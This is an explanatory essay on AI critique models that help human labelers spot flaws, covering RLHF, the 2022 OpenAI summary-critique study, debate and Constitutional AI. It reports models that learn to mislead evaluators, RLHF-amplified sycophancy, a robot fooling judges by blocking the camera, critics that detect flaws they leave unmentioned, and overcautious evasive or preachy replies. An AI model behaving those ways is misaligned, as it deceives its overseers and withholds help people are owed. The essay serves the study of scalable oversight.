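# AI Models That Write Critiques for Human Evaluators, and Their Use in Training

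## Why people who grade AI answers need help

A critique model, or critic, is a language model that reads a question and an answer and writes a critique that points out one or more flaws in the answer. OpenAI published a study of critics for summaries in 2022 and one of CriticGPT, a critic for computer code, in 2024. It intended these critiques for labelers, the people AI companies pay to rate or compare model answers. Those ratings are used in training, so a mistake that labelers make often enough can end up in the finished model's behavior. Some critics now produce training scores without anyone reading their critiques, and others comment on working engineers' code. These newer uses raise the question of whether an aid to human judgment has become mainly a source of training signal for more capable models. Answering it requires knowing first how a labeler's choice affects a model.

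### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a training method for goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as giving a helpful answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already respond to a user's question. Next, they show labelers two answers to the same prompt, record which one each labeler prefers, and use those choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single number. Finally, the first model, now called the policy, writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use a reward model because people are slow and expensive, and a training run needs far more scores than labelers could supply by hand.

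Labelers give choices and the reward model has to produce numbers, so something must connect the two. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. Give each answer a score r and a "strength" of e to the power r. The chance that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B is then A's share of the combined strength, which simplifies to:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

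If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a labeler picks A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73 percent. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, since only the difference matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the labeler's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeler picked A and 1.31 if the labeler picked B. Paul Christiano and colleagues used this formula in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), where people watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior and chose the better one. They compared the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

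### How a shared mistake becomes a habit

That formula has no term for correctness. The score r estimates what labelers will prefer, so it reflects correctness only as far as their preferences do. Random errors do limited harm. If labelers who overlooked a bug chose between two answers by tossing a coin, their errors would cancel out and the reward model would score the answers alike. Errors do more harm when many labelers err in the same direction.

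*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced CriticGPT, gives an example of code that could lead a labeler to make this kind of error. ChatGPT was asked to write a Python function that opens a file only if the file is inside the directory "/safedir". Its answer works out the file's full path and checks whether the path starts with "/safedir". The code is tidy and commented, and it works correctly on the first few paths a labeler would think to try. But it also accepts a path like "/safedir-backup/passwords.txt", which starts with the same characters even though the file is outside the directory.

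Suppose that 100 labelers compare this function with a correct but clumsier one, and 70 of them prefer the flawed version. Under this method, the score gap that best fits those choices is the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85, in favor of the flawed version. Hiring more labelers from the same pool would only make that estimate more precise.

Training the policy can then make a model wrong more often than the labelers it learned from. RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, and under that penalty the ideal result of training has a known form. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this form for its analysis. Training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the developer optimizes, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up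 to one. Suppose the starting model writes the two functions equally often. At β = 1, the trained model writes the flawed one 70 percent of the time, the same rate at which the labelers preferred it. At β = 3, it writes the flawed one 93 percent of the time. Real training only approximates this ideal, and there is little to amplify if the starting model almost never produces the bug.

Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism on sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. They took factual questions in which the user pushes toward a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers then applied best-of-N selection, sampling N answers and keeping the one the reward model ranked highest.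 A larger N produced more sycophancy on questions where the agreeing replies had scored higher, and less where the correcting replies had. Because the experiment started from finished reward models, the link to labelers rests on the theory and on earlier studies of rater bias. OpenAI also reports on its alignment blog that reward models trained on millions of human judgments can pick up labeling artifacts and biases, including sycophancy.

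OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a much older case that didn't involve language. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging the clips into thinking it was grasping the object. OpenAI fixed this by drawing thick white lines into the scene as visual cues, an early, crude way of helping evaluators see what the robot was doing.

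The best-known and most disputed experiment on code is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Ten students with Python experience judged programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. They approved 29.6 percent of the wrong programs the model wrote before RLHF and 47.9 percent of those it wrote afterward. The trained model wrote denser code with fewer helper functions, which led the students toward quick tests that the wrong programs often passed. However, the training used no human ratings. It rewarded the model for passing the two simplest unit tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because their pilot study showed people checking programs in much the same way.

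For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the setup cut off about a third of the programming problems before the model saw the end of them. It also capped the model's output at 384 tokens (word fragments), which may itself have rewarded dense code. They did not rerun the programming test, but they did rerun one of the two question-answering versions, in which the reward model had originally never seen the story that the questions were about. With the full story restored, a newer base model and step-by-step reasoning, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent and the misleading behavior did not appear. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt how much misleading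 behavior ordinary training produces. That seems right, since the mechanism is well supported but 47.9 percent can't be taken as the normal size of its effect.

### Ways of helping the evaluator

Lambert describes RLHF as one part of today's training, alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer and no labeler is needed. Help for human evaluators matters for the tasks that no program can check. In the example above, a moderate gain in labeler accuracy can change which function training favors. If a critique led 25 of the 70 mistaken labelers to notice the path bug, only 45 in 100 would prefer the flawed function, and the model trained at β = 3 would write it about 35 percent of the time instead of 93.

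Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of finding methods that help people judge AI outputs they could not judge reliably alone. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) gives the examples of finding all the flaws in a large codebase or a scientific paper. More time and better-paid experts delay the problem but do not solve it if models keep improving.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modeling, in which people first train an AI assistant on a task they can judge, then use it to help them evaluate a harder task, and repeat the process for still harder tasks. To train a model that writes novels, for instance, they would first train assistants that summarize the plot and check the grammar.

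*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a version of debate in which two AI systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

A critique is about the simplest form of either scheme. It amounts to one assistant at the first stage of the recursion, or to a debate that stops after one objection.

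### What has to be true for a critique to help

Critiques help only if checking a reported flaw is easier than finding it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI study of summaries, gives the example of software bugs, which take less work to verify than to discover. To find the hole in the path check, a labeler has to think of a neighboring directory whose name begins the same way. Once a critique mentions it, the labeler can type in such a path and see that the function accepts the path.

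RLHF as a whole depends on a different assumption, that judging an answer is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues concede that yes-or-no questions are an exception, because judging whether "yes" is right can take as much work as answering. They suggest asking for an explanation along with the answer, which would make judging the easier task again.

Critiques are hardest to use when the flaws they point out are as contestable as the answers themselves. Saunders and colleagues give the example of plans to deal with climate change. A critic might object that a plan underestimates the economic cost of a carbon tax. To check this, the labeler needs an economic forecast, which may itself depend on predictions about the effects of climate change. The labeler then has two claims to assess, and neither has become easier to judge. Irving and colleagues noticed the same problem, that a claimed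 flaw can have flaws of its own that someone must point out. They proposed debate as a way to continue this process until it reaches a statement that a person can judge. It is not yet known whether debate achieves this. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, lists four claims that still need support, including the claim that a system that does well at debate is mostly honest.

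Critics also report flaws that do not exist, which researchers call hallucinated problems. Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a sound critique of a poor one. A labeler who can check the claim loses only a few minutes, but one who cannot may believe it and pass the critic's systematic errors on to the reward model. In 2022, OpenAI listed this among the limits of its plan, noting that AI assistance can amplify even subtle biases in the assistant.

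### Where a critique can go

The earlier comment, that a similarly named directory defeats the path check, can be used in three ways. A developer can show it to a labeler who is about to compare two answers. The labeler decides whether the comment is right and gives a rating, and the developer uses the rating to train a model. In this case the critique is a labeler aid. The developer can also turn the comment into a score and train the policy on that score without anyone reading the comment, which makes the critique an automated training signal. Or the comment can appear beside the code of an engineer, who then fixes the function. A critique that someone acts on outside training, as this engineer does, is a user aid.

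Critiques written to help labelers also feed into training, because the labelers' ratings are collected for that purpose. Saunders and colleagues hoped to "ultimately use critiques for better training signal on difficult tasks." Evidence that critiques influenced a model's training therefore does little to show how they were used. It matters more whether people still read and judge the critiques, and whether the critiques mainly improve the labelers' accuracy, the next model's ability, or an engineer's code.

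Even the early proposals had people do only part of the reading. Leike and colleagues expected the user's part of the evaluation work to shrink with each stage of the recursion. Irving and colleagues planned for a model of the judge to decide most debates because human time is expensive. In an intermediate case, a critic may grade millions of answers that no person reads, after being trained on labelers' individual ratings of its earlier critiques. People then have some indirect influence on the final model, but nobody checks the specific claim that changed a given score.

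The strongest evidence that critiques still work through human judgment would be a model trained on ratings from labelers with critiques that outperforms one trained on ratings from labelers without them. Evidence that labelers read critiques in routine production work, and that critiques help people judge answers more accurately against a known truth, would also support this view. A count of flaws found is weaker evidence, because a labeler who copies hallucinated problems from a critique also reports more flaws. Evidence against this view would include accounts of critics grading released models during training with nobody reading the output, and research that measures the trained model's scores but never tests a human judge. A critic that catches many bugs by itself supports neither view, since it would be useful in all three roles. Wide use by engineers would show that critiques still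 help people, but engineers don't provide the ratings that train the models.

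## 2022: a model that points out flaws in summaries

In their 2022 study, Saunders and colleagues trained language models to summarize what a text says about one topic, a task that most people can do without help. They trained the same models to criticize the summaries, and gave the critiques to labelers who were looking for flaws. Labelers who can already judge a summary need critiques less, so the study tested whether critiques help even these labelers.

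### One model that writes, judges and rewrites

Each labeler read a short story, Wikipedia article or web article and wrote one to eight questions about it, such as what a story says about a character's disappearance. The labeler then answered each question with a summary of at most one paragraph. OpenAI wanted questions that could not be answered with a keyword search, and usually one on a topic the text did not cover, for which the right answer is a blank. The dataset had more than 6,000 questions about more than 2,000 passages.

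One passage is a story about a quiet king who gives no orders and does the work himself. It ends with thanks to "king Steve. Minecraft Steve," and the question is where the story is set. The model's answer places it in a medieval kingdom, then describes the king and the narrator. The models learned four more tasks. They judge whether an answer contains a flaw (here, yes). They write a critique, in this case that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. They judge whether a critique is valid and helpful (again, yes). Finally, they write a refinement, a new version of the answer that here sets the kingdom in the video game Minecraft.

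OpenAI trained the models with supervised fine-tuning and no reward model. Labelers did each task by hand, and the models learned to predict what the labelers had written. Most of the tasks required a model's output to work on, so OpenAI collected the data in rounds. Labelers first wrote summaries, which were used to train a model. They then rated, criticized and rewrote that model's summaries. A later model wrote 8 to 16 critiques of each answer, and labelers marked the helpful ones. The final training set for this summarization task held about 6,200 summaries, 15,300 critiques, 41,700 verdicts on critiques and 14,300 rewrites. Each critique had to raise one specific flaw, which the labeler graded as minor, medium, major or critical. A summary with no critiques counted as flawless.

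The researchers trained one model on all the jobs together so that the critic would have the same knowledge as the summarizer. A separate, weaker critic might miss a flaw simply because it knew less. For the two yes-or-no jobs, they took the probabilities that the model gave to each word and turned them into a score:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. A summary's flaw score estimates how likely a labeler is to find something wrong with it, and a critique's helpfulness score estimates how likely a labeler is to call it valid and helpful. These scores are necessary because the researchers made the model write a critique of every summary, even a perfect one.

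### Eight critiques beside each summary

In the main experiment, labelers had to list as many different flaws in a summary as they could find, reading only as much of the text as they needed. Saunders and colleagues used longer passages, roughly 2,000 to 3,800 tokens, to make any effect easier to see. Some labelers worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from the best model, minus any duplicates, sorted by helpfulness score, highest first, with the scores shown. They could copy a critique to their list with one click and then edit it.

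The best model wrote some of the summaries. For the others, a labeler wrote both an honest version and a misleading one with a serious flaw that would be hard to spot. Labelers judged each of the three kinds with and without help, which made six conditions. Six different labelers worked on each question, one per condition, and none of them had seen the text before.

Labelers who saw the model's critiques reported about 50 percent more flaws than labelers working alone. Most of the flaws they reported came from the model, and they edited only 15.3 percent of the critiques they copied. When the summaries were the model's own, labelers working alone criticized 54 percent of them and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With the critiques, labelers criticized 78 percent and the average rating fell to 4.9.

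Each extra critique was associated with about a minute of additional work, and after the researchers adjusted for that, the help itself didn't slow labelers down. In an earlier trial, labelers without help found 0.74 flaws per summary in 6.3 minutes. With four critiques to look at, they found 1.06 in 5.8 minutes, and with eight, they found 1.31 in 6.3 minutes.

Labelers changed their verdicts, but these figures don't show that the new verdicts were better. Eight suggestions might help a careful reader notice more flaws, or might just persuade a reader to object. Labelers reported more major and critical flaws, but the biggest increases were in minor flaws and in complaints that a summary had left something out. One of the published samples is a model's summary of what a text says about asynchronous programming, a way for a program to do other work while it waits. A labeler working alone gave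 it 7 out of 7. The labeler with help gave it 5, partly because the summary didn't mention that the scheduler is called an event loop. Whether that omission makes the summary worse depends on how much detail a paragraph should include.

### Why the researchers planted flaws

The misleading summaries were meant to distinguish between these two explanations. Labelers who wrote one also recorded what was wrong with it. Afterward, they read the other labelers' critiques of that summary, checked whether any covered the planted flaw, and judged whether each critique was valid.

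Labelers working alone found the planted flaw 27 percent of the time, and those with help found it 45 percent. That is an increase of two-thirds, although the paper's introduction reports an increase of 50 percent. Each rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference is roughly two and a half times its own standard error. This is good evidence, but it comes from a fairly small sample.

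Labelers did not reach the 45 percent just by accepting whatever the model wrote. Copying every suggestion would also have caught more planted flaws, but a smaller share of their critiques would have been valid. That share barely changed, from 73 percent without help to 71 percent with it, while the number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. The evidence that the model helped is weaker for flaws that the writer of the misleading summary had not thought of. Labelers found 0.24 valid new critiques per summary with help and 0.18 without, a difference smaller than the combined uncertainty of the two numbers.

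In one sample, a misleading summary describes Andrew Birkin, the brother of the actress and singer Jane Birkin, as reckless "before he moved into a silver bus." The labeler without help wrote only that the summary got certain details wrong. The labeler with help copied a critique saying that the text doesn't mention Birkin moving into a bus. The model had given that critique a helpfulness score of 0.87. In another sample, the writer took an honest summary of the duties of the Isle of Man Treasury and deleted the sentence saying that there were almost 50 of them. Neither labeler caught the omission, and the one with help copied a critique about the customs division that the model had scored at 0.04.

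Jan Leike, a co-author of the paper and the lead author of the 2018 proposal for recursive reward modeling, compared planting flaws to a randomized controlled trial when he spoke to Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Researchers take an answer, make it worse in a way they can describe, show people one of the two versions at random, and count how often they find the problem. The researchers need to know only what they changed, not the perfect answer, so the method should still work on tasks that are too hard for anyone to mark. Leike would prefer to have models plant the flaws, because people don't make the same mistakes as models. This difference is also the main weakness of the 2022 figures, because the gain from 27 to 45 percent is for flaws that people invented and put into summaries that people wrote, while labelers who rate models have to catch the mistakes that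 models make.

### Comparing two answers

RLHF depends on people choosing between two answers, and listing flaws is only a means to that choice. Saunders and colleagues started with such comparisons, as they report in an appendix. They treated the combined verdict of five unassisted labelers as the truth, and tested whether a single labeler came closer to it with critiques than without. Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement, while model-written critiques produced a small one that could have been noise. Assistance made the comparisons faster, which it never did for flaw-finding. But getting a clear answer on accuracy would have required much more labeling, and the researchers dropped the comparisons and had labelers list flaws instead.

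This result matters, even though it is in an appendix, because the critique in the "/safedir" example affected training only by changing which function labelers preferred. The 2022 results show that critiques lead labelers to list more flaws and give lower ratings, but not that a model's critiques change which of two summaries labelers prefer, or that any such change is an improvement. The success with human critiques suggests that the idea was sound and the critic was too weak. Labelers in the study also found the model's critiques substantially less helpful than human ones, which fits this explanation.

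The test may also have underrated the critic. Five unaided labelers can all miss the same flaw. If a critique leads a sixth labeler to notice it and pick the other summary, the method counts that choice as a mistake. Pooling five verdicts removes random errors but not shared ones, which do the most damage in training.

Saunders and colleagues designed the critiques to help labelers, but they didn't go on to train a summarizer on the ratings labelers gave with that help. They describe the experiment as a way to reduce the risk in that next step, since better labels should give a better training signal.

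Leike was still encouraged, writing in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that helping human evaluators had turned out to be easier than he had thought. But he said this might be because the labelers weren't very careful, or because models that aren't very smart can still be good at noticing random flaws.

### Whether the critic keeps up

A critic is useful only while it can find flaws in the newest model's answers. Better models make fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones may be harder to see. To test whether critics can still find flaws as models improve, Saunders and colleagues had five models of increasing capability each criticize its own summaries.

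Better models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, but their ability to write critiques improved faster. Labelers found no flaws in fewer than 15 percent of the weakest models' summaries and in more than 30 percent of the best models'. Even among summaries in which labelers had found a flaw themselves, larger models wrote helpful critiques of their own work more often than smaller models did. Larger models could also use their critiques to improve their summaries, while small models could not.

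The researchers did not claim that this trend always holds. Their training data contained more critiques of the larger models' summaries, which may have helped the larger critics a little. Results on simpler, artificial tasks were less consistent. They also didn't know whether the trend would hold after reinforcement learning, which could teach the summarizer to write summaries that are hard to fault.

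Later work supports the 2022 finding that better models make errors that are harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) used a single judge, GPT-4o, to check answers from weaker and stronger models. Its ability to detect wrong answers fell sharply for the strongest models. This doesn't contradict the finding about self-critique, in which the critic improved along with the summarizer, but it means developers can't keep using the same critic as models improve.

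*Hard2Verify* (2025) comes closer to the original question because it includes models that judge their own work on difficult, open-ended mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors most easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. Gemini accepted 92.86 percent of its own correct responses but 85.09 percent of GPT-5's, and it caught a smaller share of the errors in its own work than in the other two models' work. This may not show that Gemini was lenient with itself, because GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's errors, which may have been harder to see. GPT-5 was better at finding its own mistakes than Gemini was at finding its own, so even among leading models of the same year, those that wrote strong answers were not always equally good at criticizing them.

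### Flaws that a model can flag but not explain

A model may detect a problem in a summary but leave it out of its critique. For example, it might give the summary a high flaw score, which means it predicts that a labeler would find something wrong, but then write a critique that mentions only a comma. Saunders and colleagues wanted to know how often this happens, so they compared models' ability to generate answers, discriminate between better and worse answers, and critique them.

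These abilities produce different things, and a percentage of correct judgments can't be set beside a pile of critiques. The researchers' solution was to use each ability to choose answers and then see how good the chosen answers were:

- **Generation:** the model writes one answer, and that is the baseline.
- **Discrimination:** the model writes two answers and keeps the one with the lower flaw score.
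- **Critique:** the model writes two answers and one critique of each. A person decides whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the answer with the less serious flaw is kept.

This is best-of-N selection with N = 2. For summaries, people then compared the chosen answer with an ordinary answer from the same model. If answers chosen by flaw score won 60 percent of the time and those chosen with critiques won 56 percent, the gap between discrimination and critique would be 4 percentage points.

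Even a perfect chooser can't win more than 75 percent of the time. The ordinary answer can be treated as one of the two candidates, picked at random. Half the time it is the answer the chooser kept, which is a tie and counts as half a win. The other half of the time it is the rejected answer, and the chooser wins. The maximum is therefore ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75. With N candidates, the same reasoning gives 1 − 1/(2N).

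When answers are either right or wrong, there is even less to gain, because choosing between two right answers or two wrong ones makes no difference. The win rate is then (1 + accuracy after choosing − accuracy before) / 2. If a model gets half its problems right and its errors are independent, three out of four pairs contain a right answer. Perfect choosing then raises accuracy from 50 to 75 percent, for a win rate of 62.5 percent. That is only 12.5 points above chance, so a gap of a few points is a substantial part of the possible gain.

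Besides summaries, the researchers used problems for which a program could check both the answer and the critique. In the addition task, the model adds two six-digit numbers, and a critique has to identify a wrong digit and give the right one. If the model answers 1,505,629 to 505,579 + 900,050, the critique should change the first 5 to a 4. In 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, the model has to assign true or false to variables so that every clause of a formula holds, and a critique identifies a clause that fails. In the RACE task, the model answers multiple-choice questions about a passage, and a critique identifies a wrong answer and gives the right one.

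Choosing by flaw score and choosing by critique both beat not choosing at all, except where a model couldn't do the task. Choosing by flaw score worked better on summaries and 3-SAT, while choosing by critique worked better on addition and RACE. On summaries, the gap between the two methods stayed about the same size from the smallest model to the largest. So although larger models wrote better critiques, they got no closer to describing all the flaws their scores reflected.

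The favorable results for addition and RACE are partly due to the method. A critic can guess that a digit is wrong, and the checking program discards the guess if it is mistaken, but nothing checks the flaw score. Saunders and colleagues suspect that this is why critique did better. Having a person check critiques still offers this advantage, at least where checking is as easy as redoing one column of a sum.

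### What the gap means for a labeler

When the gap between discrimination and critique is positive, a labeler who depends on critiques can't assume an answer is good just because the model raises no serious objection. The model may rate an answer as probably flawed and still offer only a trivial objection, or a false one that the labeler correctly rejects. The labeler then gives the answer a good rating, and training rewards it. People chose better summaries when they saw eight critiques of each summary instead of one, but their choices still seemed worse than those based on the flaw score.

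Leike told Filan that a large gap would mean many problems slip past the people in charge because the assistant isn't trying very hard to help them. A small gap would be somewhat reassuring, even about sabotage. If one copy of a model hid malicious code in a program, a second copy should be able to recognize it, and with a small gap it would also report it. This assumes that training a model to discriminate brings out the model's knowledge. Leike thinks it does, because such training can adjust the whole network at once. Filan objected that a model trained on human judgments might learn to recognize what looks like a problem to people rather than what is one. Leike proposed training on planted flaws, where there is good reason to believe that one version really is worse. This helps only with the kinds of flaws that someone has thought to plant.

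A more innocent explanation for the gap is that a model can predict that an answer is flawed without having found the flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognize a labeler's writing style and have learned that this labeler tends to make mistakes. That would improve the flaw score but give the critic nothing to write about. The gap was also positive on 3-SAT, where there are no writing styles, so style can't fully explain it. But the study doesn't show how much of the gap on summaries comes from specific knowledge that the critic failed to express.

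Saunders and colleagues give a reason to be careful about training only on flaw scores, even if the scores choose better answers than critiques do. A flaw score is a prediction of human verdicts. If no programmer knows about some common security hole, labelers will approve code that has it, and a model trained on their verdicts will learn to approve it too. A critic might still describe the hole, and a person who reads the description could confirm that it is real.

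The researchers also tested whether critiques could identify misleading summaries without a person reading them. For pairs of honest and misleading summaries, they had the model write several critiques of each, took the highest helpfulness score, and treated the summary with the lower score as the honest one. This worked better as the model wrote more critiques, but it never did as well as the plain flaw score and seemed to level off below it. It was an early test of critiques as an automated training signal, although no training took place. The result was negative, and critiques were more useful when a person read them, at least with the models of 2022. The researchers point out that the helpfulness score may reward nitpicking, since it doesn't measure how serious a flaw is.

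The size of the gap is open to argument. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), called reducing it an important priority. Six months later, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike called the gap "surprisingly small" and said the team had since struggled to reproduce it cleanly, either on toy tasks or on a set of programs made for the purpose. The two statements are compatible, because a small gap that doesn't shrink as models grow can still be worth worrying about. But the difficulty of reproducing it makes the 2022 measurement a weak basis for any claim about how much models leave out of their critiques.

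### An easy task without an answer key

The first limitation Saunders and colleagues list is the lack of an answer key. Nobody can say objectively whether a summary should mention a particular detail, such as the event loop. A planted flaw gives each summary one known defect to check for, but everything else depends on labelers' ratings, and labelers make mistakes. In one sample, a summary said that soldiers came to take a girl's mother, when they actually came for her father. The labeler who had help recorded this as a critical error but then rated the summary 7 out of 7.

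When several labelers ranked the same critiques, they agreed about 75 percent of the time, the same as when they ranked summaries. Critiques are supposed to help because a reported flaw is easier to check than to find. Agreement is only a rough measure of difficulty, but here it provides no evidence that labelers found critiques easier to judge than summaries. Many critiques were about missing details, and how much a missing detail matters is as much a question of taste as the quality of the summary.

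The task was also easy. A labeler needs at most about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, so a critic could save little time and labelers were unlikely to miss much. The researchers warn that a gain on an easy task might not carry over to a hard one. On harder material, labelers would overlook more, so a good critic could contribute more, but they would also be worse at telling a real problem from a hallucinated one. The critic had also learned only by imitating labelers, so it was unlikely to raise an objection that no labeler would have thought of. McAleese and colleagues, who call this study the closest predecessor of CriticGPT, later changed both the task and the training by moving to real programming questions and using RLHF to train the critic.

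The last limit, which is harder to fix, is that the approach assumes a model can put a flaw into words. People can tell a cat from a dog in a photograph without being able to explain how, and a model might likewise detect that an answer is wrong without being able to say why. *Inside-Out* (2025) found something similar for facts. It trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of three language models to predict whether an answer was correct. The classifier ranked answers better than methods that use only the models' outputs, by an average relative margin of 40 percent. On 9 percent of the questions, it ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced the true answer once in 1,000 attempts. The paper tested facts rather than flaws in arguments, but a critic also needs to be able to state a fact to correct an error with it.

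Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They inserted an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the written reasoning of models that think step by step before they answer. On school math problems, three versions of DeepSeek-R1 explicitly corrected the mistake less than 6 percent of the time. In 55 to 78 percent of cases, the reasoning ended in the wrong result but the final answer was right. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from another family, explicitly corrected the mistake in 42.7 percent of cases, so the lack of explicit correction isn't a fixed property of such models.

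Phan and colleagues conclude that the models detect errors internally without mentioning them in writing. The effect persisted when they tested whether the models had memorized the answers or were ignoring the faulty reasoning and solving the problem afresh. It was much weaker for mistakes the models made themselves. On the original problems, the smallest DeepSeek model reasoned its way to a wrong result 17.5 percent of the time and recovered in only about one in nine of those cases. The model would rarely make a slip like the inserted 3 + 4 = 6 itself, which may be why it could recover so easily. The flaws that Saunders and colleagues planted could likewise have made their critic look better than it was.

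## 2022 to 2024: models that critique and revise their own answers

A developer can also give a critique to the model that wrote the answer and ask it to improve the answer, so that no person has to read the critique. Saunders and colleagues tried this in 2022 with the same models whose critiques they showed to labelers. Other researchers soon used the idea to produce training data and to improve answers at inference time. These methods have no labeler to throw out bad critiques, so they depend on how well the model can judge its own work.

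### Rewriting summaries

The summarization models had learned to refine a summary either by addressing a critique of it or by improving it directly, without a critique. Refinements that used a critique were better than direct ones only when the researchers selected the critique by best-of-N, generating several and keeping the one with the highest helpfulness score. Choosing from more critiques seemed to produce better refinements, although the results were noisy.

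Some summaries had no flaws, so refining them could only make them worse. The researchers therefore kept the original whenever the model gave it a better flaw score than the new version. With this rule, the larger models' refinements clearly beat their original summaries, while the smaller models' refinements made little or no difference. Without it, the small models did exceptionally badly when they used a critique to refine a summary.

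Writing critiques takes extra computation that the model could use in other ways. Writing eight new summaries from scratch and keeping the one with the best flaw score took roughly as much computation as choosing among critiques and then refining, and it worked about as well. Writing eight refinements without any critique and keeping the best may have worked better still. The experiment therefore showed that a large model can use a good critique, but it did not show that writing critiques is the best use of the extra computation.

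### Constitutional AI

In December 2022, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method for training a model on answers it had revised using its own critiques. Anthropic had trained an earlier assistant on labelers' ratings of how helpful and how harmful its replies were. Those labelers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the ratings of harm with a short list of written principles, called a constitution.

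The method starts with a model that tends to go along with harmful requests because Anthropic had trained it only to be helpful. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack. The model then receives a prewritten instruction to identify ways its reply is harmful, unethical or illegal. It writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. After a second instruction to revise the reply, the model advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble.

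Anthropic repeated this cycle four times for each prompt, each time drawing one of 16 principles at random. It used about 183,000 prompts. People trying to provoke the model wrote 42,496 of them, and a model wrote the rest. Anthropic then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised replies, mixed with ordinary helpful replies to keep the model useful. The training examples left out the critiques, so a critique could affect the new model only through the revision it led to.

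The second stage resembled RLHF, with a model in place of the human labeler. The fine-tuned model wrote two replies to a harmful prompt. Another model read both replies, labeled A and B, and chose one according to a principle, such as picking the less harmful reply. Anthropic used the relative probabilities the model assigned to A and B as the label, so the label also reflected how close the choice was. Anthropic trained a reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it to train the assistant with reinforcement learning.

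The AI comparisons replaced all the human labels about harm. Anthropic kept the human labels about helpfulness, which shaped both the starting model and the reward model. People also wrote the principles, the worked examples in the instructions and almost a quarter of the harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues said their ultimate goal was to make human supervision more efficient, not to remove it. They also warned that needing less human feedback makes it easier to release systems that people have not thoroughly tested and observed.

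Crowdworkers who compared the finished models found the constitutional one less harmful than a model trained on human labels about harm, and it was almost never evasive. But this result can't be credited entirely to the AI labels, because Anthropic told the crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The people who produced the older human labels had no such instruction, so the model trained on those labels had learned to be evasive. When trained too long on the AI labels, the constitutional model scolded users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts.

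Anthropic tested whether the critiques were necessary by having models revise their replies with and without writing a critique first, then scoring the results with a reward model trained on human judgments of harm. Critiques helped the smaller models but made no noticeable difference for the large ones. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated. In one sample, a user asked how to steal from a grocery store, and by the fourth round the model was objecting that its discussion of illegality might be too intense for young children. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original replies, probably because a capable model can identify harmful content without a critique when told to remove it. Anthropic kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent and help it identify subtler harms.

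### Critiques at answering time

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used critiques without any training. The model answers a question, then critiques and rewrites its answer for up to four rounds, with access to its earlier drafts and critiques. Examples in the instructions show it how to name the part that needs changing and propose a specific change. In one case, the model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. In its critique, it notes that this is slow and suggests the formula n(n+1)/2, which it uses in the next version.

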